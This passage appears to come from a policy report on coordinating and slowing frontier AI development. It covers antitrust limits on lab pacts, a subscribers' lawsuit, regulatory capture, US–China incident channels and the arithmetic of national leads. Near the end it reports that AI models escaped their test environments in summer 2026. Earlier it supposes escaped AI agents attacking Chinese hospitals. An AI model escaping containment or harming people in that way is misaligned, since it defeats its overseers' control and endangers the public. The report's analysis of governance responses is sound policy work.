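Some remedies don't need a new federal law. The founders could sign a contract under which each deposits a large sum with the authority and forfeits it for a serious violation. The authority would then not have to collect a fine from an unwilling company. An independent panel would have to judge violations, since a board made up of rivals might be too harsh, or too lenient in the hope of leniency later. The contract would also need to require a year or more of notice before a lab could resign, so that a lab planning to break a rule couldn't leave first.

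Insurance could also help. Insurers might charge a lab less if an accredited auditor had approved its safeguards, as the nuclear insurer does for plants with good INPO grades. But INPO's utilities had to insure plants worth billions of dollars, whereas a rich lab might prefer to cover its own losses. The harm from a catastrophe would also be too large for any ordinary insurer to cover.

INPO's annual meeting would be the easiest thing to copy. The frontier labs are few, their chief executives know one another, and the labs all recruit from the same small group of researchers. The authority could grade each lab's safeguards and show every grade to every chief executive. Publishing the grades would be better still, because job candidates and customers could then act on them. Safeguard grades would not reveal how close the labs were in capability, so they should avoid the kind of openness that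 can speed up a race.

State governments could supply some of the legal backing that Washington has withheld. Illinois already requires outside audits of large developers. If it and other states accepted only auditors that met the authority's standards, a lab that left the authority would still need such an auditor. But a private body founded by the labs would then decide who could audit them, so the states would need to oversee it as the SEC oversees FINRA, with the right to reject its rules, inspect its work and reopen its decisions. It would also be sensible to require that most of its board come from outside the industry, as FINRA's does.

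The hardest problem is that some labs may never join. If the three founders agreed to a real waiting period and Meta or xAI did not, each founder would have good reason to leave as soon as an outsider came close to catching up. The nuclear industry avoided this problem because every utility joined and none gained by staying out. The brokerage industry avoided it because Congress made membership compulsory. The labs' first plan had the backing of a government that might have done so too. Their second plan can set useful standards for companies that want them, but it would probably delay only labs already willing to wait.

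## Could the organisation protect the leading labs from competition?

If every leading lab joined the authority and agreed to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, each could test more carefully without falling behind the others. But customers would wait longer for better models, and no lab would need to worry that a rival might release one sooner. Rivals who agree to slow down also agree to limit what they produce, which antitrust law exists largely to prevent.

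A delay can hurt customers but still benefit the public overall. Suppose better models are worth $10 billion a month to their users, and the labs agree to delay them by three months, which costs users $30 billion. If the delay also lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, its expected benefit to the public is $100 billion. Antitrust judges usually look at effects on competition and customers, so they might count the loss to users without weighing it against the lower risk of disaster.

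Outsiders would also have reason to question the labs' motives. In the original two-lab example, an agreement to be careful raises each lab's payoff from 12.5 to 42.5, entirely because a disaster becomes less likely. Real labs would also save money on chips and salaries, and might be able to charge more for older models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the labs are drawn by safety and how much by easier profits.

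### Tests, release conditions and limits on pace

The legal risk grows with how much the labs promise one another.

| What the labs share | Example | What each lab still decides alone | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety tests** | All use the same test for help with biological weapons | Whether and when to release a model | Low |
| **Release conditions** | Nobody releases a model that fails the test | When to train and release models that pass | Uncertain |
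| **Limits on pace** | Everyone waits 60 days between models | Very little about timing | High |

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Judges usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach lawyers call the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as deals between rivals to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court could treat a coordinated pause the same way.

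Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, cheap engineering would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a lab. But a lab that relied on this argument would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

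He applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other labs pause work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, greater if each lab signs a contract with a shared auditor who triggers the pauses, and greatest if the labs sign an agreement with one another. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

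Governments have already taken action against companies for agreeing to hold back technical improvements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements kept cars dirtier, whereas a pause is supposed to make AI safer. But the Commission also told the carmakers that it had no objection to some of their shared technical standards, which suggests that labs might be freer to agree on common AI tests than on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

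European law specifically forbids agreements between rivals that limit "technical development", but such an agreement can still be legal if it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to and leaves enough competition. Companies mostly have to judge this for themselves, because the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). A soft safe harbour exists for some standards that competitors agree on, but only for sustainability standards. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, and it is fairly lenient towards voluntary technical standards that anyone can help write. That would suit shared tests, but a voluntary limit on the pace of development wouldn't slow the race.

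### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that a slowdown would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a lab slowing down on its own or to labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

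Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs accuse the labs of proposing, accepting and confirming the agreement in public. Their case contains no leaked documents or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the labs knew they were taking a legal risk. They want triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement. No ruling had been reported by early December.

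The case looks weak based on what the labs had said by then. They had set no dates or limits. Altman had promised to admit outside evaluators, and Musk had written only "Dario is right". A judge may well decide that agreeing with an essay is not the same as making a deal. Anthropic's training delay in November adds little to the case, since a company can legally slow down on its own. But if the labs signed an agreement on pace, the next plaintiffs would have much better evidence.

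### A waiver, guidance or a law

Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between labs, or at least enable them with a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, which officials would not have to join. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. They may have been thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Labs can probably compare tests and report incidents without a waiver, but agreeing to limit their pace is legally much riskier.

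The government has been unfriendly to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators were more willing to help. Earlier in the year, they had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. A separate bill from Senators Banks and Schiff in July would have exempted labs that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Such an exemption would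 not cover an agreement to slow down.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from officials would help. One said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors. Another objected to asking antitrust officials to weigh competition against safety, because they lack the expertise and could end up weighing competition against many other social and economic goals too. A third wanted the government to regulate frontier models directly. Only one was open to an exemption.

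In July the Justice Department and the FTC were updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Clear guidelines would make joint testing easier, because fear of an investigation may deter even useful cooperation, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues. Officials would find it harder to approve a speed limit. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, told the two agencies that the main question should be whether a collaboration harms consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A speed limit would probably do both, at least for a while.

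Labs could also use existing laws. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, believes these leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though a favourable answer does not stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they coordinate under an agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Nobody has tested whether it could cover slower AI development. It would also require officials to be present when the labs coordinate, which Amodei's waiver would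 not.

Felstead explains that if Congress ordered labs to stop at a certain capability threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The limit would also bind labs that never wanted to join.

An international organisation could not give American labs this protection by itself, because foreign orders are an uncertain defence in American courts. Chinese vitamin C makers told an American court that their government had made them fix prices. A jury found against them in 2013, and the court ordered them to pay about $147 million. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021. Jurisdictional certification would avoid much of this problem, since each country would write the organisation's standards into its own law. Labs would then be obeying their own government instead of making a deal with their rivals.

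### How the labs could come to run their regulator

A government mandate would not rule out capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates more than the public. For frontier AI, this could happen without anyone taking a bribe:

1. The organisation needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the labs. It therefore relies on the labs to explain what is dangerous, what is practical and how long tests should take.
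2. It recruits from the labs and may depend on their money. Its staff know that a lab could later hire them for several times their salary.
3. The labs help to write the first rules and naturally suggest what they already do. They comply at almost no cost, while anyone who works differently has to change.
4. Officials get used to judging newcomers by how closely they resemble the leading labs. When the labs find a rule inconvenient, they know whom to call.

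Licensing has kept out newcomers before. From 1938 to 1978, a federal board decided which airlines could fly between American states. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications to start scheduled airlines and approved none. Flights within California, which the board didn't control, cost about half as much as flights of similar length elsewhere. The board asked whether the market needed another airline. An AI organisation should instead have to license any lab that meets the safety standard, however many labs already exist.

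Established companies can also use private safety bodies to block competitors. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose code most American states had adopted, considered a proposal to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited about 230 new members to vote against it at the annual meeting, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the companies. Safety was a convenient argument for the steel companies because there were real questions about whether plastic pipes gave off toxic fumes in a fire, just as there are real questions about open-weight models.

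Capture can also make rules too weak. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, whose main worry was that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Fifteen of them mentioned companies' power to set the agenda. Anthropic's draft bill, which would have let evaluators certify themselves, fits this concern better than the fear that rules would shield the leading labs from competition. Both small developers and careless large ones could have complied with it fairly easily.

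### What happens to start-ups and open-weight developers?

Safety rules have fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's budget. If testing, security and reporting cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of the budget of a lab that spends $10 billion a year, but 20% for a start-up that spends $100 million.

Good figures on the cost of compliance for frontier models are scarce. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system for high-risk AI, but the estimate was for ordinary products, such as software that sorts job applications. Evidence from privacy law suggests that the worry about regulation favouring large firms is reasonable. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) studied more than 27,000 websites when Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. Websites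 cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and were more likely to drop small ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the change had faded by the end of that year, although it lasted in advertising.

The AI industry has less competition to lose. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes parts of its supply chain as already monopolies or oligopolies. The main American proposals exempt all but the biggest developers, so the companies most at risk are challengers just large enough for the rules to apply. They would have all the duties of a leading lab with much less money.

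The form of a speed limit also matters to the leading labs. Suppose the leading lab scores 100 on some measure of capability and a challenger scores 60. If the rules let every lab improve by up to 50% a year and both do, they reach 150 and 90, then 225 and 135, and the challenger never catches up. If the rules instead cap every lab at 120 in the first year, the challenger is free to close the gap. The leading labs would probably prefer the percentage limit, so someone else should choose which form to use.

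Open-weight developers have a different problem, because a rule that a lab must be able to withdraw a model or monitor its use would ban open weights no matter how harmless the model was. It would be fairer to ask every developer to show that its model is safe in the form it releases. For an open-weight model, testers would have to try removing the safeguards, since users can. Some powerful open-weight models would fail, and their developers could reasonably complain that a closed model with the same abilities had passed. But the open-weight model would pose a different danger, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

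### Who should set the pace?

Nvidia and Meta, whose leaders opposed the planned federal regulator, have long objected to leaving AI to a few cautious companies. In June 2025, Huang said that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. In 2024, when Meta's best models were open-weight, Zuckerberg argued that open models would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. Both men's positions also served their companies, because Nvidia sells more chips when labs race and Meta would have had to follow rules that its rivals helped to design. Almost everyone in this dispute would profit from their own advice, so it is more useful to ask what each rule would do than who supports it.

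Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't think he should be the one to decide. Karpf points out that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent without the force of law. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator who sits beside its staff and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for audits and $27 million for other work in 2000.

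The comparison with Andersen is a little unfair to METR, which takes no money from AI companies. Karpf's point about the law is stronger, and Amodei partly agrees with it, since he wants governments to make evaluators compulsory. Who writes the requirement is still in dispute, and Karpf has good reason not to leave that to the labs.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore wants the public to take a direct part in governing AI. She is a political theorist who helps to design citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen by lottery hear from experts, discuss a question over several weekends and make recommendations. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended lifting the country's near-total ban on abortion, a subject politicians had avoided for years. Two-thirds of voters voted to lift it the next year. A lab would also find it hard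 to capture people who serve only once, though it could still influence which experts they hear.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that an assembly is poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident and may deliberate too slowly for an emergency. Citizens could instead decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, how long a delay is justified and who may order one, and officials would then act within those limits. An international assembly would be harder to organise, and governments might ignore it, but at least the labs would not have written its conclusions.

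### Keeping the organisation independent

If the organisation were publicly funded, labs couldn't threaten to withhold money from it, though a government could. Compulsory fees are a reasonable alternative if labs can't bargain over them. American drug companies have paid fees to the drug regulator since 1992. Congress renews these fees every five years, after the regulator negotiates with the industry over goals such as how quickly it will review new drugs. An AI organisation should set its fees by a fixed formula and not negotiate review times with the labs.

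A board with an outside majority, like FINRA's, would still need its own technical staff, or its members would end up relying on the labs' technical judgment. The organisation should also limit how many votes a company and its allies can cast, so that nobody can pack a vote as the steel companies did.

Limits on moving between labs and the organisation are harder to get right. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. A similar rule would make it harder for a lab to reward a lenient inspector with a job. But a long ban would put off the people the organisation most needs, and the danger may be smaller than it looks. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more American bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, which suggests banks were hiring people who understood the rules, not repaying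 favours. A one-year wait and better pay would be a sensible compromise.

Published decisions would let outsiders notice capture early. For each rule, the organisation could publish who proposed it, what danger it addresses and which labs already met it. For each licence application, it could publish how long the applicant waited and the reasons for any refusal. If the rules never forced a leading lab to change its plans, while newcomers waited twice as long as the leading labs for approval, the public would have good reason to suspect capture.

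Thresholds would keep most start-ups out of the system. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but LawAI points out that the same is true of a 65 mile-an-hour speed limit, and governments still set speed limits. A company's size is a reasonable basis for deciding its paperwork and fees, but not for exempting its models from tests for catastrophic abilities, since a small company's model could be just as dangerous. The organisation could test small companies' models at public expense, so that start-ups wouldn't have to pay the same bill as Google.

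## Would the United States and China take part, and would it help if one stayed out?

Congress could end much of the race between American labs by making them all wait before they use new models for research. But the wait would also reduce the United States' lead over China, so a government that fears losing that lead has little reason to require the wait.

Governments therefore face much the same choice as the two labs in the earlier example, except that nobody can fine a government for going fast. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even Amodei, who wants a slower pace, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Rules that cause little delay avoid this problem,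 and better security against theft even helps a country protect its lead.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US government has opposed binding international rules for more than a year. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He accepted, however, that the technology has harmful elements that need careful management.

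Washington is more willing to deal with China directly. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that week, and both governments then announced a "communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits. Their official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

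In November Bessent added that the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that they made no commitment to slow development. Two days before the Shenzhen summit ended, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at the summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it does not restrict the labs.

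The channel could still prevent a disaster. If AI agents escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese hospitals, a quick warning might persuade China that the attack was not deliberate. The warning would work only if the lab told its own government promptly and someone in Beijing answered. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

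Hotlines can lead to further agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and less than two months later they and Britain signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But those countries had already been negotiating over tests for years, whereas the United States and China have not begun to negotiate limits on AI.

China talks about international rules much more warmly than the United States does. In July Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, and later, in Shenzhen, he urged the two countries to coordinate on AI security and keep the technology under human control. But calling for restraint is easier for the country that is behind, and China has not shown that it would let outsiders check its labs. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson,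 Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. They also see no reason for the United States to sign an enforceable agreement, since it can regulate its own companies whenever it likes.

### China's own organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found it. They include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be based in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no power to license labs, inspect them or punish members.

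The United States stayed out of WAICO. China is the only founder with labs near the frontier, so WAICO resembles the club that Altman wants the United States to lead, in that one country has the best models and the others mostly want to use them. Two such clubs might compete for members by offering cheaper access and easier rules, much as shipping registries compete for shipowners. For now governments don't have to choose. Kazakhstan, for example, has joined WAICO and also signed the September call for an international institution.

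### What the UN and Britain could add

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it. The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, was open to all 193 member states, and 163 sent delegations, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The panel presented its first report there.

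Neither body can give orders to a lab or a government. The panel could still help an eventual agreement, since countries that disagree about the danger will not agree on a limit. But the United States has resisted even this modest role. In February 2026 it was one of two countries that voted against the panel's 40 members, whom the General Assembly approved with 117 votes. Tony Oweke, who helped to create both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review them only in 2027 or 2028, when they might get "more teeth". Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, suggests that the UN concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. The United States and China have promised each other something similar, and her proposal would extend it to every country.

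Britain hopes to bring the United States and China into one agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered his country as an honest broker in September (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he proposed a Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). The G20's leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham concedes that finding controls both the United States and China accept will not be easy (Sputnik, *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准*, 2026).

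The G20 has the right members for this, including the United States, China and the European Union. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so a compact that Trump could sign would probably resemble the voluntary White House accord. Krasodomski also thinks the plan needs both powers (*How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026). Britain has put an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so if the summit fails, it will have neither. The summit also comes 14 months after Amodei's September warning, which covered only the following six to twelve months.

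### If all the major powers joined

Only an agreement that included both the United States and China could slow every leading lab. It would also be the hardest to design, because even an equal slowdown would affect one country more than the other.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If both countries halve their pace, China needs twelve months to reach today's American level, so the time it takes to match each new American capability doubles. Like any challenger, China would probably prefer a fixed ceiling on capability, which the United States would oppose. They might compromise on a ceiling that rises on a schedule, or the United States might keep its lead and share some of the benefits, as in the bargain Stafford and Trager modelled.

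Both governments would also want exceptions for their armed forces. Military projects could use the same chips and methods as companies, so a secret military project could undo a limit on civilian labs. The agreement could start with the number of chips in large data centres, because a suspicious government is more likely to let outsiders count its chips than inspect its models.

### If only the United States and its allies joined

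Most frontier labs are American, so the United States could slow them without allies. Allies would add other labs, such as Mistral in France, and control of chipmaking equipment. The main question is how long the organisation's members could keep to a slower pace if China did not slow down.

If the members have a lead of L months and cut their pace to a fraction s of normal, while an outsider keeps its own pace, the lead lasts

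L / (1 − s) months.

If the members have a six-month lead and slow to half the normal pace, an outsider that continues at the normal pace will catch up in twelve months. In that time, the outsider makes twelve months' progress and the members make six.

| Members' pace | How long the lead lasts | Normal progress the members make | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 18 months' worth | 6 months |
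| Half | 12 months | 6 months' worth | 6 months |
| Complete stop | 6 months | None | 6 months |

Members can gain at most six months, because delaying by more than their lead would put them behind. A gentler slowdown spreads the same delay over a longer period. They would do best to save the delay for when extra time is most useful, such as when AI models first become able to build their successors with little help. They would also be wise to keep some of their lead, since a close race is especially dangerous in many of the models described earlier. If they kept two months, they would gain four.

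The result changes if the outsider's pace is not fixed:

- **The outsider learns from the members' models.** If copying raises its pace by a quarter, the six-month lead lasts only eight months at half pace, and the members gain four months.
- **The outsider depends on the members' progress.** Suppose half of its progress comes from following their latest work. When they halve their pace, its own falls to three-quarters. The lead then lasts 24 months and the members gain twelve.
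- **The outsider sees a chance to win.** If it responds by working 50% faster, the lead lasts six months and the members gain three.

Distillation could produce either of the first two effects. A Chinese lab could keep learning from existing American models for some time after American labs slowed down, but a lab that could only copy would never overtake them. If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, as some American officials say, those officials should worry less about what China would do during a slowdown.

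The calculation also assumes that both sides were progressing equally fast beforehand. If AI has made American labs twice as fast as Chinese ones, the American labs could halve their pace and keep their whole lead. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier makes this conceivable. But Chinese labs also use AI in their research, and no outside evaluator has published a similar study of a Chinese lab.

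### If only countries without leading labs joined

Most of the countries behind the September call have no frontier lab. They could check what enters their markets, but they could not stop a lab in California or Hangzhou from training its next model. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that the brakes "sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

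The ban on anti-personnel landmines is a partly encouraging precedent for such a group. In 1997, 122 countries signed it without the United States, Russia or China. Legal trade in the mines almost ended, and even the United States stopped exporting them for many years. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined. Countries without frontier labs would find an AI treaty easier to keep, since they would not be giving up a weapon or a lead. But because they have no such labs, their treaty would do little to slow the race unless it closed their markets to labs that refused to slow down.

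Such a group could still prepare rules that the United States and China might adopt later. If its tests were good and several large markets already used them, American labs might prefer one familiar standard to dozens of national ones. This is more likely to lead to common tests than to a common limit on how fast labs develop AI.

### Who should begin?

Amodei would begin with democracies, while the United States seeks safety coordination with China and holds "the line on export controls". The democracies trust one another more, so they could act soon. But the export controls would make China, which most wants to discuss chips, less willing to accept the group's limits. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute remained unresolved after the summit. Analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that new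 American restrictions on AI chips could strain relations.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, want China to take part from the start. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues there published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and monitor runs above 10²². Members would gather their AI chips in monitored data centres and prohibit research that could lead towards superintelligence or make cheating easier. Leading labs passed 10²⁴ FLOP years ago, so the treaty would go much further than slowing them down. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

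The two sides disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. If six extra months would be enough, the United States and its allies could gain that time without China. If making superintelligence safe takes ten years, as some researchers fear, no plausible American lead is long enough and an agreement without China would fail. Both sides also have to guess what China would do. The ozone treaty offers some support for starting without China, which joined four years later, once rich countries had agreed to pay. It is weaker evidence for an AI agreement because no country risked losing a race to China during those four years.

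Others would rather act through companies or national law, because either is faster. Anthropic began letting in METR's embedded evaluators about a month after promising to do so. California passed SB 53 within a year of its introduction. Schüür thinks that countries should handle whatever they can at national level. This approach suits testing, security and whistleblower protection, which can help even if nobody else adopts them, and which an international organisation could copy. But it is still limited by the national lead, so it can only be a first step for anyone who wants a long slowdown.

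### How long would it take to set up?

Earlier bodies took anywhere from nine months to thirteen years.

| Body | Starting point | First result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial Action Task Force** | G7 decision, July 1989 | Recommendations, April 1990 | 9 months |
| **WAICO** | Chinese proposal, July 2025 | Signed agreement, July 2026 | 1 year |
| **UN scientific panel on AI** | UN agreement to create it, September 2024 | First report, July 2026 | 1 year 10 months |
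| **International Civil Aviation Organization** | Treaty signed, December 1944 | Opened, April 1947 | 2 years 4 months |
| **International Atomic Energy Agency** | President Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 | Founded, July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| **Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons** | American draft treaty, April 1984 | Opened, April 1997 | 13 years |

The bodies with the strongest inspection powers took longest, although the starting points are not strictly comparable. The aviation treaty, for example, was already complete at the point from which its time is counted here. The Financial Action Task Force was quick because a few governments created it without a treaty, and it began by writing recommendations.

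AI would change a great deal during any of these periods. If the computing power of the largest AI data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would more than double in nine months and grow to about 70 times its current level in the time it took to found the IAEA.

Governments could shorten the wait by starting with a temporary body. Aviation had one within months of its 1944 conference, well before the permanent organisation opened. For AI, a few governments could agree on tests and incident reports in the first year, while negotiating separately over inspections and limits. They should let the temporary body update technical thresholds so that each change doesn't require new negotiations.

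### Would it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues think that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI disaster makes inaction too damaging. They do not want a disaster, but they argue that a crisis can briefly weaken the governments and companies that block agreement, and that those who have prepared will shape what follows. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new international rules. They treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

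Governments can act quickly after a disaster, as they did after Chernobyl in 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the accident for two days, until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Five months later, countries adopted one convention that requires them to warn others of such accidents and another on emergency help. Both were fairly easy to accept, and the IAEA already existed to run them. A binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants took until 1994. Countries also agreed quickly on new banking rules after the 2008 crisis but were slow to adopt them.

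AI had a smaller shock of this kind in the summer of 2026, when models escaped their test environments. Within about four months, governments and labs produced the incident channel, the September call, the White House accord and the Paris declaration. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March that coordination was "close to impossible", which now looks too pessimistic about talks and warnings. They have so far been right about binding limits, since none of these agreements restricts what a lab may build.

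A larger disaster might not help. If Chinese hospitals failed after an attack by an American model, China might blame the US government and speed up its own military AI. Waiting for a disaster is also a poor plan because some could be impossible to recover from. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) want governments to start building an international AI agency now. The Option Space, a newsletter, reviewed past disasters in public health, nuclear power and the environment, and concluded that cooperation seems to depend on five conditions being in place before the crisis. Its selected cases can't establish a rule, but they support preparing early.

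Chatham House recommends drafting treaties in advance and leaving hard questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until governments decide whether to bring the treaties into force. That would make drafting easier, but it would postpone the questions that divide the United States and China. Such a delay can last decades. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty is still not in force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

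A temporary commission nevertheless built the treaty's worldwide network of sensors, which has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI organisation could also train its evaluators, agree on tests and connect its incident channels before any treaty takes effect. It would be better for its own treaty to take effect with fewer members, so that one absent government could not block it.
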